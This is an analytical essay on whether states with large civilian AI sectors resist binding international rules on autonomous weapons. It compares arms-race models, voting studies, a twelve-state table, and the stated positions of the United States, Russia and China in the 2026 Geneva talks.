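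In this model, both states pause if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough. If they are much less concerned, both race, especially when they are nearly level. At intermediate levels of concern, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will race, or the leader may pause while the trailing state tries to overtake it. A joint pause is easier when the winner would gain a smaller advantage. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but readers can check how the results change with the assumptions.

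*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models each state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. In this model, a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure, so both states race and neglect safety. But the model leaves out any loss from an AI disaster, so it cannot show whether fear of a disaster would make the states stop racing.

Racing can also continue when winning is no longer worthwhile. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in sufficiently large markets firms race even though they should expect success to leave them worse off. Their model is about companies, which lack an army's concerns and a government's power to sign treaties. Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement between states to stop racing will be more stable if the first to break it gains only a small increase in its chance of winning.

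Most of these models assume a single prize, such as the first superintelligent AI. Autonomous weapons offer no comparable prize, because a rival can copy or counter each new drone. The models are therefore more relevant to fears about superintelligence than to the treaty under discussion in Geneva.

### Whether "arms race" is the right term

Scharre argued in 2019 that talk of an arms race was dangerous because it could lead every country to rush unsafe systems into service. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* argued that the term was also wrong, because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, and spending on it was far too small. Wallace put normal growth in defence budgets at 4 or 5 per cent a year and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a later interview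 with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and said the real contest was over who could adopt the technology best.

Spending on military AI has grown quickly from this low base. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation. The 2021 figure is less than a fifth of the $5 billion estimate for the year before, so the two must cover different things. Fast growth in one small item is normal for a new technology, and Wallace's test applies to military spending as a whole.

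Other critics question whether racing makes sense. CEPA, a Washington think tank, asks in *AI and Arms Races* how anyone would measure who was ahead. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going faster may not benefit even a selfish competitor. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the supposed race with China is not a race and is not worth running.

The case for the term "arms race" has grown stronger since Scharre made his argument. The Kroc Institute notes that in January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to accelerate American "military AI dominance". The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees one barely controlled race between companies and another between the United States and China, with little sign of an arms control agreement. Charles Ferguson argues that AI now determines how well drones find targets and avoid defences, so drone production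 and AI have become part of the same competition. He expects Ukraine to make ten million drones in 2026, while Russia also mass-produces them.

Drone production in Russia and Ukraine comes closest to a traditional arms race, since each country is making as many weapons as it can in response to the other. But they are already at war, and neither has one of the world's leading civilian AI programmes. The United States has one, but Charles Ferguson believes it lost the war with Iran, and he blames its failure to build large AI-enabled drone forces. By his account, leadership in civilian AI did not bring military superiority.

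Armed forces sometimes cut testing short even without a rival to beat. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, the American armed forces ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a hazardous type of airflow. That airflow caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* attributes the missing tests to schedule pressure, and the programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had taken priority over them. Fear that a rival was about to field a similar weapon would have added to that pressure.

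## Whether states with larger civilian AI programmes resist more

If civilian AI gives states a separate reason to refuse limits on military AI, those with larger civilian programmes should resist more than others with similar armies and enemies. Researchers have compared states' positions on autonomous weapons several times, but nobody seems to have tested this exact prediction.

### Statistical studies of states' positions

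In the closest test, *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots*, Rosendorf (2021) examined why about 30 countries supported a preventive ban on autonomous weapons. The theory was that a state favours such a ban when it lacks the means or the motive to develop the weapons itself. Rosendorf used cross-sectional data, which compare many countries at one point in time, to estimate how the probability of supporting a ban varied with a country's characteristics.

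States with greater financial and technological capacity were less likely to support a ban. Democracies and autocracies were both less likely to support one than governments that mix the two. States with a strong humanitarian orientation, or with deep involvement in certain arms control regimes, were more likely to support one.

The argument from civilian AI predicts the result on capacity, but so do several other explanations. Rich and technically advanced states tend to have strong armies and arms industries as well as AI companies. In the conclusion, Rosendorf names Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States as countries that will be very hard to bring in if campaigners insist on prohibition. Russia's inclusion suggests that the capacity that matters need not be civilian.

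Supporting a ban is also a demanding test of whether a state accepts limits. The Future of Life Institute's *The Political Landscape* (2025) cites a count of 129 states in favour of binding rules, 12 opposed and 54 undecided. A government that wanted strict regulation without a complete ban would be among the 129 but not among Rosendorf's 30. Rosendorf's study may therefore partly explain why states prefer regulation to a ban, rather than why they refuse both.

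A report by students in India tested six possible predictors of a country's position on a ban. Technical capability and military requirements correlated significantly with positions, but domestic development of autonomous weapons, ethics and human rights, public opinion and the potential for trade did not. The students then used the significant predictors in a linear regression to guess the positions of countries that had not declared one. Failure to find a correlation is weak evidence that none exists, especially for trade potential, which is a vague measure when hardly anyone has sold these weapons.

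*Welcoming the "Killer Robot"*, Harrison Montoya's 2024 undergraduate thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, compared the United States, Brazil, China, Russia and Egypt. It considered three explanations, which were humanitarian beliefs, democracy and the ability to develop autonomous weapons soon, and found them equally well supported. Five countries are too few to separate explanations that overlap so much.

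None of these studies reports an effect of civilian AI separate from military power. "Technological capacity" could refer to a country's chip designers or to its missile engineers, and testing the argument requires knowing which.

Peace Research Center Prague's *new article on democracy and state support for arms control* describes a study in which Tobias Risse used General Assembly votes from 1994 to 2016 and hand-coded 1,178 resolutions. Democracies were more likely to support conventional arms control, whoever had proposed it. Rosendorf, by contrast, found that democracies were less likely than mixed regimes to support a ban on autonomous weapons. Both findings could hold, because most resolutions require much less of a government than a ban does, so a democracy could easily vote for such resolutions and still refuse a ban.

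### Twelve states compared

The table roughly compares twelve states' civilian AI investment, military spending and General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons. It measures civilian AI by private investment in AI companies from 2013 to 2024. This leaves out government money and large companies' spending on their own research, so it probably understates civilian AI spending in China and Russia. The military spending figures are SIPRI's estimates for 2024.

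On 22 October 2026, fifty states called for a strict mandate to negotiate a draft protocol in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. The last column's account of the conference is mostly based on a second summary of the Guardian's reporting, Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The entries for India and Canada show their positions in April 2025.

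| State | Private AI investment, 2013–24 | Military spending, 2024 | Share of GDP | Votes against or abstentions, 2024 and 2025 | Position on binding rules, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About $470bn | $997bn | 3.4% | Against in 2025 | Opposed; proposed a non-binding instrument |
| China | About $120bn | $314bn | 1.7% | Abstained twice | Willing to have a protocol |
| United Kingdom | $10–30bn | $82bn | 2.3% | None | Preferred a non-binding agreement |
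| Canada | $10–30bn | $29bn | 1.3% | None | Undeclared (2025) |
| Israel | $10–30bn | $47bn | 8.8% | Abstained, then against | Opposed a timetable for binding rules |
| Germany | $10–30bn | $88bn | 1.9% | None | Joined the October call, then less firm |
| India | $10–30bn | $86bn | 2.3% | Abstained in 2024 | Thought a treaty premature (2025) |
| France | $10–30bn | $65bn | 2.1% | None | Joined the October call, then less firm |
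| South Korea | $5–10bn | $48bn | 2.6% | None | Preferred a non-binding agreement |
| Japan | $5–10bn | $55bn | 1.4% | None | Preferred a non-binding agreement |
| Russia | Under $5bn | $149bn | 7.1% | Against twice | Opposed any negotiations |
| Brazil | Under $5bn | $21bn | 1.0% | None | Proposed a protocol within a year |

Seven of the twelve states can reasonably count as resisting binding rules: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, India, South Korea, Japan and Russia. If private AI investment is the measure, states with more civilian AI do not resist more. Four of the eight states with more than $10 billion of such investment resist, compared with three of the four with less.

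The last column is more informative than the votes. Britain, Japan and South Korea did not object in the General Assembly in either year, but in Geneva they preferred a non-binding agreement.

### The cases that do not fit

Russia has one of the weakest civilian AI sectors in the table, yet it resisted limits harder than any other state in Geneva. Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and the internet company Yandex build their own language models, but sanctions have made advanced chips hard to get and many engineers have left since 2022. A state can therefore refuse limits without a strong civilian AI programme. Russia may expect its state-run arms industry to give it a military lead, or it may refuse for reasons that have little to do with AI.

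France and Germany both have strong AI research, yet both joined the October call. France is home to Mistral, one of Europe's leading developers of language models. According to Bot Mutiny, France said the expert group's September report was a good enough basis for a mandate that "bans completely autonomous weapons systems" and regulates partly autonomous ones. Germany's governing parties had promised in 2021 to work for an international ban on lethal weapons that operate entirely without human control.

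Accounts conflict over what France and Germany did at the conference. The Guardian, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, listed them among the countries that resisted a new law and wanted a non-binding agreement. But the same article reported that European and NATO states had supported a new protocol or said they were willing to have one. The campaigner quoted in The Straits Times said that France, Germany and Britain wanted negotiations that left the legal status of the result open. Most likely, the two governments wanted negotiations to begin and were ready to give up the guarantee of a binding result, perhaps to win over the Americans. On that reading, they still resisted less than Britain, which had not joined the October call.

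China's willingness to have a protocol is the hardest fact to reconcile with the argument, since China has the second-largest civilian AI programme in the world. One answer is that China would give up very little. Hoppenbrouwers (2024), in *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, writes that China defines autonomous weapons so narrowly that its proposed ban would not cover those likely to appear on a battlefield. France's wording raises a similar doubt, because a ban on "completely" autonomous weapons would barely restrict a country that plans to build only partly autonomous ones.

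These definitions weaken every comparison of this kind, including the statistical studies, because two governments can both support a ban but mean different weapons. A better measure of resistance would be based on which of a state's own weapons programmes a proposal would stop, but governments seldom publish enough to determine that.

India seems to resist limits because it fears they would stop it from catching up, whereas the argument is that leading states resist them to keep their lead. *The Political Landscape* reports that India calls a treaty premature and worries about widening the "technology gap" between states. India already uses AI to control swarms of drones and to support intelligence work, according to Hoppenbrouwers. A larger civilian programme could make India either more confident of catching up under a treaty or more determined not to be bound by one.

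Canada has been one of the most important centres of AI research since the 1980s, and much of the work behind today's models comes from Toronto and Montreal. Yet it has not openly opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2019 its prime minister, Justin Trudeau, instructed the foreign minister to promote international efforts to ban these weapons, but by April 2025 the government had not declared an official position on a treaty.

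South Korea fits the argument better. Slijper and colleagues found that it feared regulation would hamper civilian AI, and it still prefers a non-binding agreement. But it also faces North Korea across a fortified border, so it would have a reason to resist limits even without an AI industry to protect.

### When a state changes its vote

Comparing a state with itself at an earlier date avoids some of these problems, because its geography, enemies and legal traditions stay roughly the same. The United States first voted against the General Assembly's resolution in 2025. American civilian AI grew that year, but it had also grown in previous years, when the United States did not vote against the resolution. The presidency had changed hands since the previous vote, which is a much simpler explanation for the sudden change.

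India dropped its opposition to the resolution over the same period, while its AI industry was expanding. If growth in civilian AI steadily pushed governments to resist limits, India's opposition should have become stronger.

These changes do not rule out an effect of civilian AI. A large programme might limit the positions a government will consider, so that an American president of either party would refuse a strict treaty but only some would vote against a mild resolution. But investment in AI changes too slowly to explain most of the year-to-year shifts in governments' positions.

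### Military power and threat

Total military spending predicts which of the twelve states resist limits little better than the size of their civilian AI programmes does. Four of the six largest spenders resist, as do three of the six smallest. Germany spends slightly more than India and almost twice as much as Israel, but it is more willing than either to negotiate.

Spending as a share of GDP matches states' positions far better. All six states that spend the largest shares resist: Israel, Russia, the United States, South Korea, Britain and India. Japan is the only resister among the other six. If share and position were unrelated, the chance that all six would be among the seven resisters would be 7 in 924, or less than 1 per cent.

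That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because this was the third measure tried, and trying enough measures on twelve states will eventually produce one that fits. France and Germany spend shares only slightly smaller than Britain's and India's, so a modest change in their budgets could reorder the list. If France and Germany counted as resisters because of what they reportedly said at the conference, the chance would rise to about 9 per cent.

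Still, the pattern makes sense, because governments usually spend a large share of their income on their armed forces when they are fighting, expect to fight or have promised to defend others, and each of these is a reason to keep a useful weapon. Military spending therefore does not distinguish the effect of a strong army from the effect of a threatening neighbour.

Hoppenbrouwers argues that a country's geopolitical situation determines its position more than whether it belongs to the Global South. Brazil and Mexico, which are far from where armies are likely to use autonomous weapons, have joined smaller countries in criticising them. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that Brazil spoke for 42 countries in September 2025 when it said they were ready to negotiate, and that more than 70 took this view a year later. Countries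 closer to conflicts are more often sceptical. Türkiye, for example, makes autonomous attack drones and does not want new law.

*The Political Landscape* lists twelve opponents of a treaty: Australia, Belarus, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, Poland, Russia, the two Koreas, the United Kingdom and the United States. They also fit this explanation fairly well, since at least eight of them are at war or have a heavily armed and hostile neighbour. Belarus, Estonia, Poland and North Korea have small civilian AI programmes, so we would not have expected their opposition from the size of those programmes.

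A threat can lead a government both to seek limits on weapons and to prepare to acquire them, as Pakistan's case shows. Pakistan supports legal restrictions and told the conference that the decision would determine the convention's credibility, according to Løvold. But Hoppenbrouwers writes that Pakistan would rather match India's autonomous weapons than go without them if there is no treaty, and that it has set aside money for military AI. A state in this position wants a limit because it fears its rival, as the trailing state does in the worked example, while India, the stronger of the two, resists one.

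Risse found a somewhat different effect in arms control generally. According to the Peace Research Center Prague, rivalry with a stronger state discourages countries that are not major powers from supporting limits. Poland and Estonia, which border Russia, fit this finding, but Pakistan, a rival of India, does not, though India may not be a major power by Risse's definition.

Ukraine is the hardest case for the explanation that states resist limits because they face threats. No country in Europe faces a more immediate threat or depends more on drones. Ukraine abstained in the General Assembly in 2024, but Bot Mutiny lists it among the states that expressed support for a new protocol in November 2026 or a willingness to have one. It may have expected a protocol to leave its own drones legal, or wanted to stay close to the European governments that supply it.

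### Alliances and arms exports

Allies of the United States might resist limits because Washington does, or because they expect to buy American weapons. The 2025 vote is a simple test of this, because the United States switched to voting against the resolution that year. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea all have defence treaties with the United States, and none of them followed its switch. Israel did move to voting against, but it had already been abstaining before the American change.

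The alliance may matter more in closed negotiations than in public votes. Britain, Japan and South Korea preferred a non-binding agreement in Geneva, as the United States did. But Belgium, another NATO member, helped propose a binding protocol within a year, and Italy joined the October call. An American security guarantee could make a treaty easier to accept, as it probably did for West Germany and Japan when they renounced nuclear weapons.

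Arms exporters have a commercial reason to oppose limits, but exports do not fully explain which states resist. Bode and Huelss, who study how norms develop around autonomous weapons, note that many of the ten largest arms exporters were developing such weapons or planning to. The United States, Russia, Britain, Israel and South Korea are all large exporters that resist. But France, Germany and Italy are also large exporters, and they joined the October call. India and Japan resist even though India mainly imports weapons and Japan has exported very few. The Indian students also found no correlation with trade potential.

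A narrower version of the claim covers only states that make autonomous weapons. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University in Sweden, asserts that the states most active in developing these weapons are the ones that block limits. The United States, Russia and Israel fit that pattern. The Indian students, however, found no significant correlation between domestic development and a country's position. Both could be right, because one or two states are enough to block limits, while a correlation depends on the positions of all states. China develops such weapons but did not block limits, and many states that make none have stayed undecided.

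### Legal doctrine and public opinion

The United States, Russia, Israel, India and Britain have all argued that existing humanitarian law is enough to regulate autonomous weapons. If sincere, this argument would explain their positions without reference to AI. But a government that wants to keep a weapon has a reason to call existing law sufficient, so the argument may result from its position rather than cause it.

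A state's record on other weapons is more informative. Of the twelve states, the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and South Korea have stayed outside the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. All of these except China also resist binding rules on autonomous weapons. Of the six that joined the mine ban, only Britain and Japan resist such rules. Landmines contain no AI and do not depend on a civilian technology sector, so this overlap suggests that many of these governments would have resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons even with small civilian AI programmes.

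Britain accepted the bans on landmines and cluster munitions but says that existing law can deal with autonomous weapons. This suggests that a general objection to new weapons law does not fully explain its position. Its greater caution about this technology could come from its civilian AI industry, the expected military value of the weapons or uncertainty about what they will be able to do.

Public opinion explains very little of the difference between governments. Jungherr and colleagues found the same unease about fully autonomous lethal force in Britain, China, France, Germany and the United States, whose governments took quite different positions in Geneva. Their survey gives some support to the threat explanation, because people in Europe who distrusted Russia were more favourable to military AI.

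### How much twelve states can show

A comparison this small can easily miss a real effect. Suppose that 70 per cent of all states with strong civilian AI programmes resisted limits, and only 40 per cent of the others did. In a sample of eight states with strong programmes and four with weaker ones, the first group would still appear no more resistant than the second about one time in five. The table is therefore evidence against a very strong link, such as nearly every leader in AI refusing and nearly every other state signing, but it cannot rule out a moderate one.

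The twelve states are not independent observations either. Germany, France and Italy signed the same call, and allies discuss their positions before they meet. The states are also not a random sample. Most of the 128 parties to the CCW have small armies and small AI industries, and most of them support binding rules. Adding them would make resistance correlate strongly with both civilian AI and military power. The correlation with civilian AI would be much like the one Rosendorf found for technological capacity. A larger sample helps only if it contains enough states that are strong in civilian AI and weak in military power, or the reverse.

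Few states have strong civilian AI and modest armed forces, or the reverse. Canada is an example of the first and Russia of the second, and their positions support the explanation from military power. Only the United States and China have civilian AI programmes of the very largest size. If civilian AI affects a government's position only when the programme is enormous, those two states are the only test cases, and they took different sides on a binding protocol in November 2026.

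The argument's prediction fits best when similar states are compared. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, permanent seats on the Security Council, comparable military budgets and the same main adversary. Britain has attracted more than twice as much private investment in AI as France and, as the argument predicts, it resisted more, since France joined the October call and Britain did not. But Britain is also closer to the United States in intelligence and defence, and France often coordinates its diplomacy with the rest of the European Union, which Britain has left. To attribute the difference to AI, one would want evidence from inside the British government, such as advice to ministers on what a protocol would cost the country's AI companies.

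## What the United States, China and Russia say about being bound

The United States, Russia and China have publicly explained their positions on a treaty many times since 2017, though governments rarely publish the advice their ministers receive. Direct evidence for the argument would be an official statement that limits on military AI would harm a country's civilian AI sector or take away a military lead that depends on that sector. All three governments have said things close to this, but rarely as their main reason for opposing a treaty.

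### The American case against new law

International humanitarian law already requires armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions before they attack. The United States says these rules are enough. *The Future of Warfare* (2025), from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, quotes a 2024 US submission to the UN secretary-general. The United States wrote that existing law "does not prohibit the use of autonomy in weapon systems" and that no "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every situation.

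According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), American delegates in Geneva have repeatedly argued that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, that commanders and operators stay accountable whatever weapon they use, and that a fixed standard of human control would handicap American forces against adversaries not bound by one. But a treaty would constrain every member equally, so it would handicap American forces only if their adversaries stayed out or cheated. In the worked example that risk is *qd*, the expected damage from cheating, and a state can worry about it whether or not it has any AI companies.

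In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. A commander who honestly believed that a drone would attack only tanks might meet the American standard even if nobody could stop the drone in flight. The American wording follows a 2012 Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The commercial boom in AI had barely begun in 2012, so it cannot have caused the original policy, though it could have made the Pentagon more determined to keep it.

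The United States also says that autonomy can spare civilians. In a March 2018 working paper, it cited examples such as munitions that disarm themselves, software that estimates the effects of a strike, and automatic guidance that makes strikes more precise. It said states should encourage such innovation rather than stigmatise or ban it. This is a reasonable objection to a total ban but a weaker one to the two-tier approach, which would leave many precise weapons legal.

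For years the United States favoured non-binding texts as an alternative to binding limits. In December 2021 SpaceWar, a military news site, quoted the American official Josh Dorosin as favouring a "non-binding code of conduct". In 2023 the United States launched its own political declaration on responsible military AI, which dozens of states endorsed. The second Trump administration has been less interested even in non-binding efforts. It declined to sign the A Coruña declaration in February 2026. In June it stayed away from the first UN meeting on military AI in general, as Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, although the meeting could not have bound anyone.

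According to the argument, states will most strongly resist limits that affect civilian work, but in Geneva the United States has mainly objected to a rule for commanders.

### Speed and commercial AI in American strategy

American officials are more open about military advantage when they address their own armed forces. In its 2018 AI strategy, the Pentagon warned that failing to adopt AI would leave the country with outdated weapons, weaker alliances and less access to markets. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Volpi Hiebert describes the 2025 National Security Strategy as a vow to dominate autonomous weapons.

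Hegseth's strategy memo of January 2026 goes furthest, calling military AI a race in which "speed wins". It tells the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within thirty days of public release and orders officials to find and remove bureaucratic barriers. Hegseth accepts the risks of imperfect AI because he considers the risks of moving too slowly greater. The memo also says that private-sector innovation in America is driving the race, and lists computing power, model development and capital markets among the country's advantages.

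The Pentagon therefore believes that civilian AI gives the United States a military lead. The memo is good evidence for the third premise, or at least for the belief behind it, because it is an instruction to subordinates, written with less need to please foreign diplomats. But it covers the Pentagon's own procurement and rules, and does not cite the lead as a reason to refuse a treaty. That connection is a plausible inference, though a force ordered to field new software within a month would dislike treaty rules on testing and human control even if government laboratories had written the software.

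The administration has been equally frank about protecting civilian AI from regulation. In February 2025 Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. That July the White House's AI Action Plan said that many international bodies had promoted burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct. In September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

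None of these statements is about autonomous weapons in particular, but a government that distrusts all international rules on AI will probably distrust rules on military AI too. This distrust may help explain why the United States now avoids even non-binding talks. It explains less about US opposition to a treaty, which is older. The Biden administration also rejected a binding instrument, though it wanted more regulation of civilian AI than Trump's.

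### Russia's defence of civilian research

Russia has made the most explicit claims that limits on weapons could harm civilian AI. In a working paper of November 2017, it said that the difficulty of separating civilian from military work on autonomous systems was still an essential obstacle to the talks, and that it was "hardly acceptable" for the talks to restrict the benefits of autonomous technology. In another paper for the expert group, Russia (2018) asked that no working definition of the weapons undermine research in "peaceful robotics and artificial intelligence".

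Russia repeated this request to the UN secretary-general in a 2024 paper on autonomous weapons and extended it to all military AI in 2025. For the UN talks of June 2026, Russia (2026) submitted a longer paper that called restrictions on "legitimate innovation and technological progress" unacceptable. It opposed discriminatory export controls and wanted to leave it to each state, with no international role, to make private companies comply with the law. It also suggested that governments discuss how to draw a clear line between civilian and military AI. An agreed line would protect civilian research, but diplomats could spend years looking for one.

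These papers contain the fourth premise almost word for word, but they come from Russia, which has a small civilian AI sector. According to the 2026 paper, the Western idea of "responsible" military AI serves "to consolidate the leading positions of a certain group of countries", leaving them free to act while holding back others. Russia therefore says it refuses a limit because the limit would keep it behind, whereas the argument is that leaders in civilian AI refuse limits to keep their lead.

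Russia's other reasons resemble the American ones. It argues that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own methods of human control, which might include testing, limits on targets or a way to switch the weapon off. Its proposed definition of an autonomous weapon covers only fully autonomous unmanned equipment "other than ordnance". Ordnance includes munitions, so the definition could exclude one of the most likely kinds of autonomous weapon, an attack drone that destroys itself when it hits a target.

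Russia also says that autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than tired or frightened soldiers and so protect civilians. Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) contrasts this claim with the war in Ukraine, where short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 per cent more casualties than the year before. People steered most of these drones, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate autonomous ones would be. But investigators have documented Russian drone pilots hunting civilians, which makes it hard to believe that concern for civilians drives Russian policy.

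At a UN debate in May 2023, a Russian diplomat said more bluntly that many delegations gave priority to human control, but "for the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different". The remark, which Volpi Hiebert quotes, is more consistent with a wish to keep useful weapons than with worry about the country's robotics laboratories.

### Who wanted the principle on peaceful uses

The CCW's 2019 guiding principle on peaceful uses already contains the protection Russia asked for. The expert group had first listed the principle among ten possible ones in August 2018.

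It is unclear which delegation proposed the wording. Russia is the strongest candidate, since it had made the same point in November 2017 and again in the spring of 2018, but others wanted something similar. In April 2018 China said the group should not prejudge the outcome of its discussions in a way that might impede AI development. According to *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*, an article in the Indian monthly *Seminar*, India warned against "premature, unnecessary" prohibitions and did not want the underlying technologies stigmatised. An Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, was chairing the group at the time. The United States had also objected to stigmatising new technology in its March 2018 paper.

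States with very different civilian AI sectors therefore wanted this protection, and many supporters of a treaty accepted it too, because the parties adopted the principles by consensus. Similar clauses are common in arms control. The Biological Weapons Convention requires its members to avoid hampering each other's economic and technological development, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has a comparable article. Developing countries valued such clauses because they feared that richer states would use the treaties as an excuse to withhold technology. The principle on peaceful uses is good evidence that governments worry about civilian AI. But states have often asked for such a clause and then signed the treaty, so the principle does little to show that this worry makes them refuse limits.

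If harm to civilian research were Russia's main objection, the principle protecting that research should have made Russia more willing to negotiate. Seven years after the parties adopted the principle, Russia still refused to accept the word "negotiate", although nobody in Geneva was proposing to restrict civilian laboratories.

### What China would ban

China has supported a treaty since at least 2016, when it suggested a protocol on the use of autonomous weapons similar to the one on blinding lasers. In April 2018 its delegation called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Such a ban would let an armed force build the weapons, store them and learn to fight with them, so it could respond quickly if an enemy broke the ban.

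China's proposed ban was also very narrow. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) lists the five characteristics in China's definition of the weapons. In a 2022 working paper, China kept these characteristics as the test for "unacceptable" weapons. It proposed to ban only weapons with all five and to regulate the rest.

| Characteristic | What it means | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
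| Lethality | The weapon can kill | Systems that only jam or disable equipment |
| Full autonomy | No human intervenes at any point in the task | Drones whose operator can step in |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | Drones with a command to abort |
| Indiscriminate effect | It attacks regardless of conditions and targets | Weapons that recognise particular targets |
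| Evolution | It learns in use and exceeds human expectations | Weapons with software that stays fixed in the field |

Kania points out that no armed force seems to want a weapon that its own operators cannot stop. The fourth characteristic, indiscriminate effect, limits the ban to weapons that would be illegal anyway, because existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks. A drone that chose and attacked soldiers by itself would fall outside the ban if its operator could recall it, even if the operator never did.

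China has since added conditions about timing. In October 2019 it told the General Assembly that a binding instrument was necessary "to prevent automated killing by machines". By 2024 it supported one only "when conditions are ripe", a position it restated in October 2025. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (March 2026) explains that the conditions are agreement on what the weapons are and on what a treaty would cover. China abstained on the General Assembly's resolution in November 2025, and according to the article there was no reason to expect a marked change.

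However, the expert group agreed on a definition in September 2026, and two months later China was willing to support a protocol. This timing is consistent with the conditions China had stated. It is also possible that China offered its support because it expected Russia to block the protocol, and so did not expect to be bound by it.

China's main demand on military AI in general is that no state seek a decisive lead. Its ambassador, Li Song, told the CCW in December 2021 that China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", the South China Morning Post reported in *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. In *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeats this position, calls for human control of weapons and asks states to reduce the risks of military AI "while not hindering innovation and peaceful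 uses". China does not propose ending the military use of AI, which its ambassador, Shen Jian, called an irreversible trend at the UN talks in June 2026, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

China's official account of the A Coruña summit stressed human control and the role of the United Nations. The fullest explanation of why China did not sign the summit's declaration comes from Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Beijing committee. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Jin wrote that the declaration was vague, did nothing to offset the advantages of states that had moved early, and might entrench Western technological dominance. Jin also wrote that China was catching up quickly and needed room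 for its own research, development and deployment.

Jin's explanation of the American refusal states the argument's mechanism more clearly than any other source here. He wrote that Washington feared rules would slow its development of the technology and erode its lead. But Jin was a journalist describing a rival's motives, so his report is better evidence of how people in Beijing interpret American refusals than of why the Americans refused. It slightly supports the sixth premise, because he took the refusal as a sign that the United States wanted to contain its competitors.

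### Two readings of China's record

On a favourable reading, China wants some limits because it fears losing an unrestricted race. Its 2019 defence white paper, which Kania quotes, warned of "technology surprise" and a widening technological gap. A state that believes it is behind has good reason to ask others not to seek absolute superiority. China's leaders also have a domestic reason to insist on human control, since the Communist Party has always wanted a firm grip on its armed forces. But the same wish for control could also lead them to automate. Researchers whom Volpi Hiebert cites think that distrust of senior officers, many of whom Xi has purged, makes automation more attractive to the leadership.

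The unfavourable reading is that China supports a treaty to restrain others. Kania connects this support with "legal warfare", a Chinese doctrine of using law to constrain and discredit an opponent while avoiding constraints oneself. In November 2019, a month after China called for a binding instrument, the American defence secretary accused Chinese manufacturers of selling the Middle East drones that they advertised as fully autonomous.

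*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), an article for the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), makes the stronger claim that China intends to cheat. It argues that American courts would enforce a treaty against the American government and its companies, while the Communist Party could ignore it at home. As evidence, it cites China's record on trade agreements, Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control treaties. Claude, an AI model, drafted much of the article, including the passage on verification, but Dodge and Hochberg wrote the part containing the claim about Chinese intentions themselves.

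Their evidence shows that authoritarian states have cheated, which is a good reason to want verification, but it does not show what China intends. The Chinese proposals they criticise are also about governing AI as a whole, including a new international organisation, rather than a protocol on autonomous weapons. If China is behind in AI, as they believe, it has a reason to want a limit even if it intends to comply, like the trailing state in the worked example, which signs without planning to cheat.

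China's proposed ban is so narrow that China could comply and still build almost everything it is known to want. This is evidence against a plan to cheat. A state that expected to break a treaty while its rivals obeyed would want the treaty to forbid as much as possible, because each additional prohibition would bind only its rivals. The narrow proposal suggests that China expects to have to keep its promises, or at least to face consequences for breaking them, and has therefore promised little. The unfavourable reading is more convincing as a claim that China drafted the proposal cleverly than as a claim that it plans to cheat.

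### Why the two leaders in civilian AI differ

The United States and China both did not join the A Coruña declaration, say that rules must not hinder innovation, and are developing military AI as fast as they can. They disagree about whether there should be a treaty on autonomous weapons. Their expectations might explain this difference, but the size of their civilian sectors cannot.

If China has the same civilian cost and fear of cheating as the leader in the worked example, each worth 1, but expects to trail by 0.5, its total is only 1.5. That is far below 4.5, so China signs. The argument can therefore account for China, but only by relying mainly on the expected lead. It also predicts that China will become less willing to sign as it catches up. Jin's remark that a fast-rising China needs room to develop fits this prediction, as does China's refusal of the 2024 and 2026 REAIM documents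 after it endorsed the 2023 one. But in Geneva, China was more open to a protocol in 2026 than it had seemed a year earlier, which does not fit.

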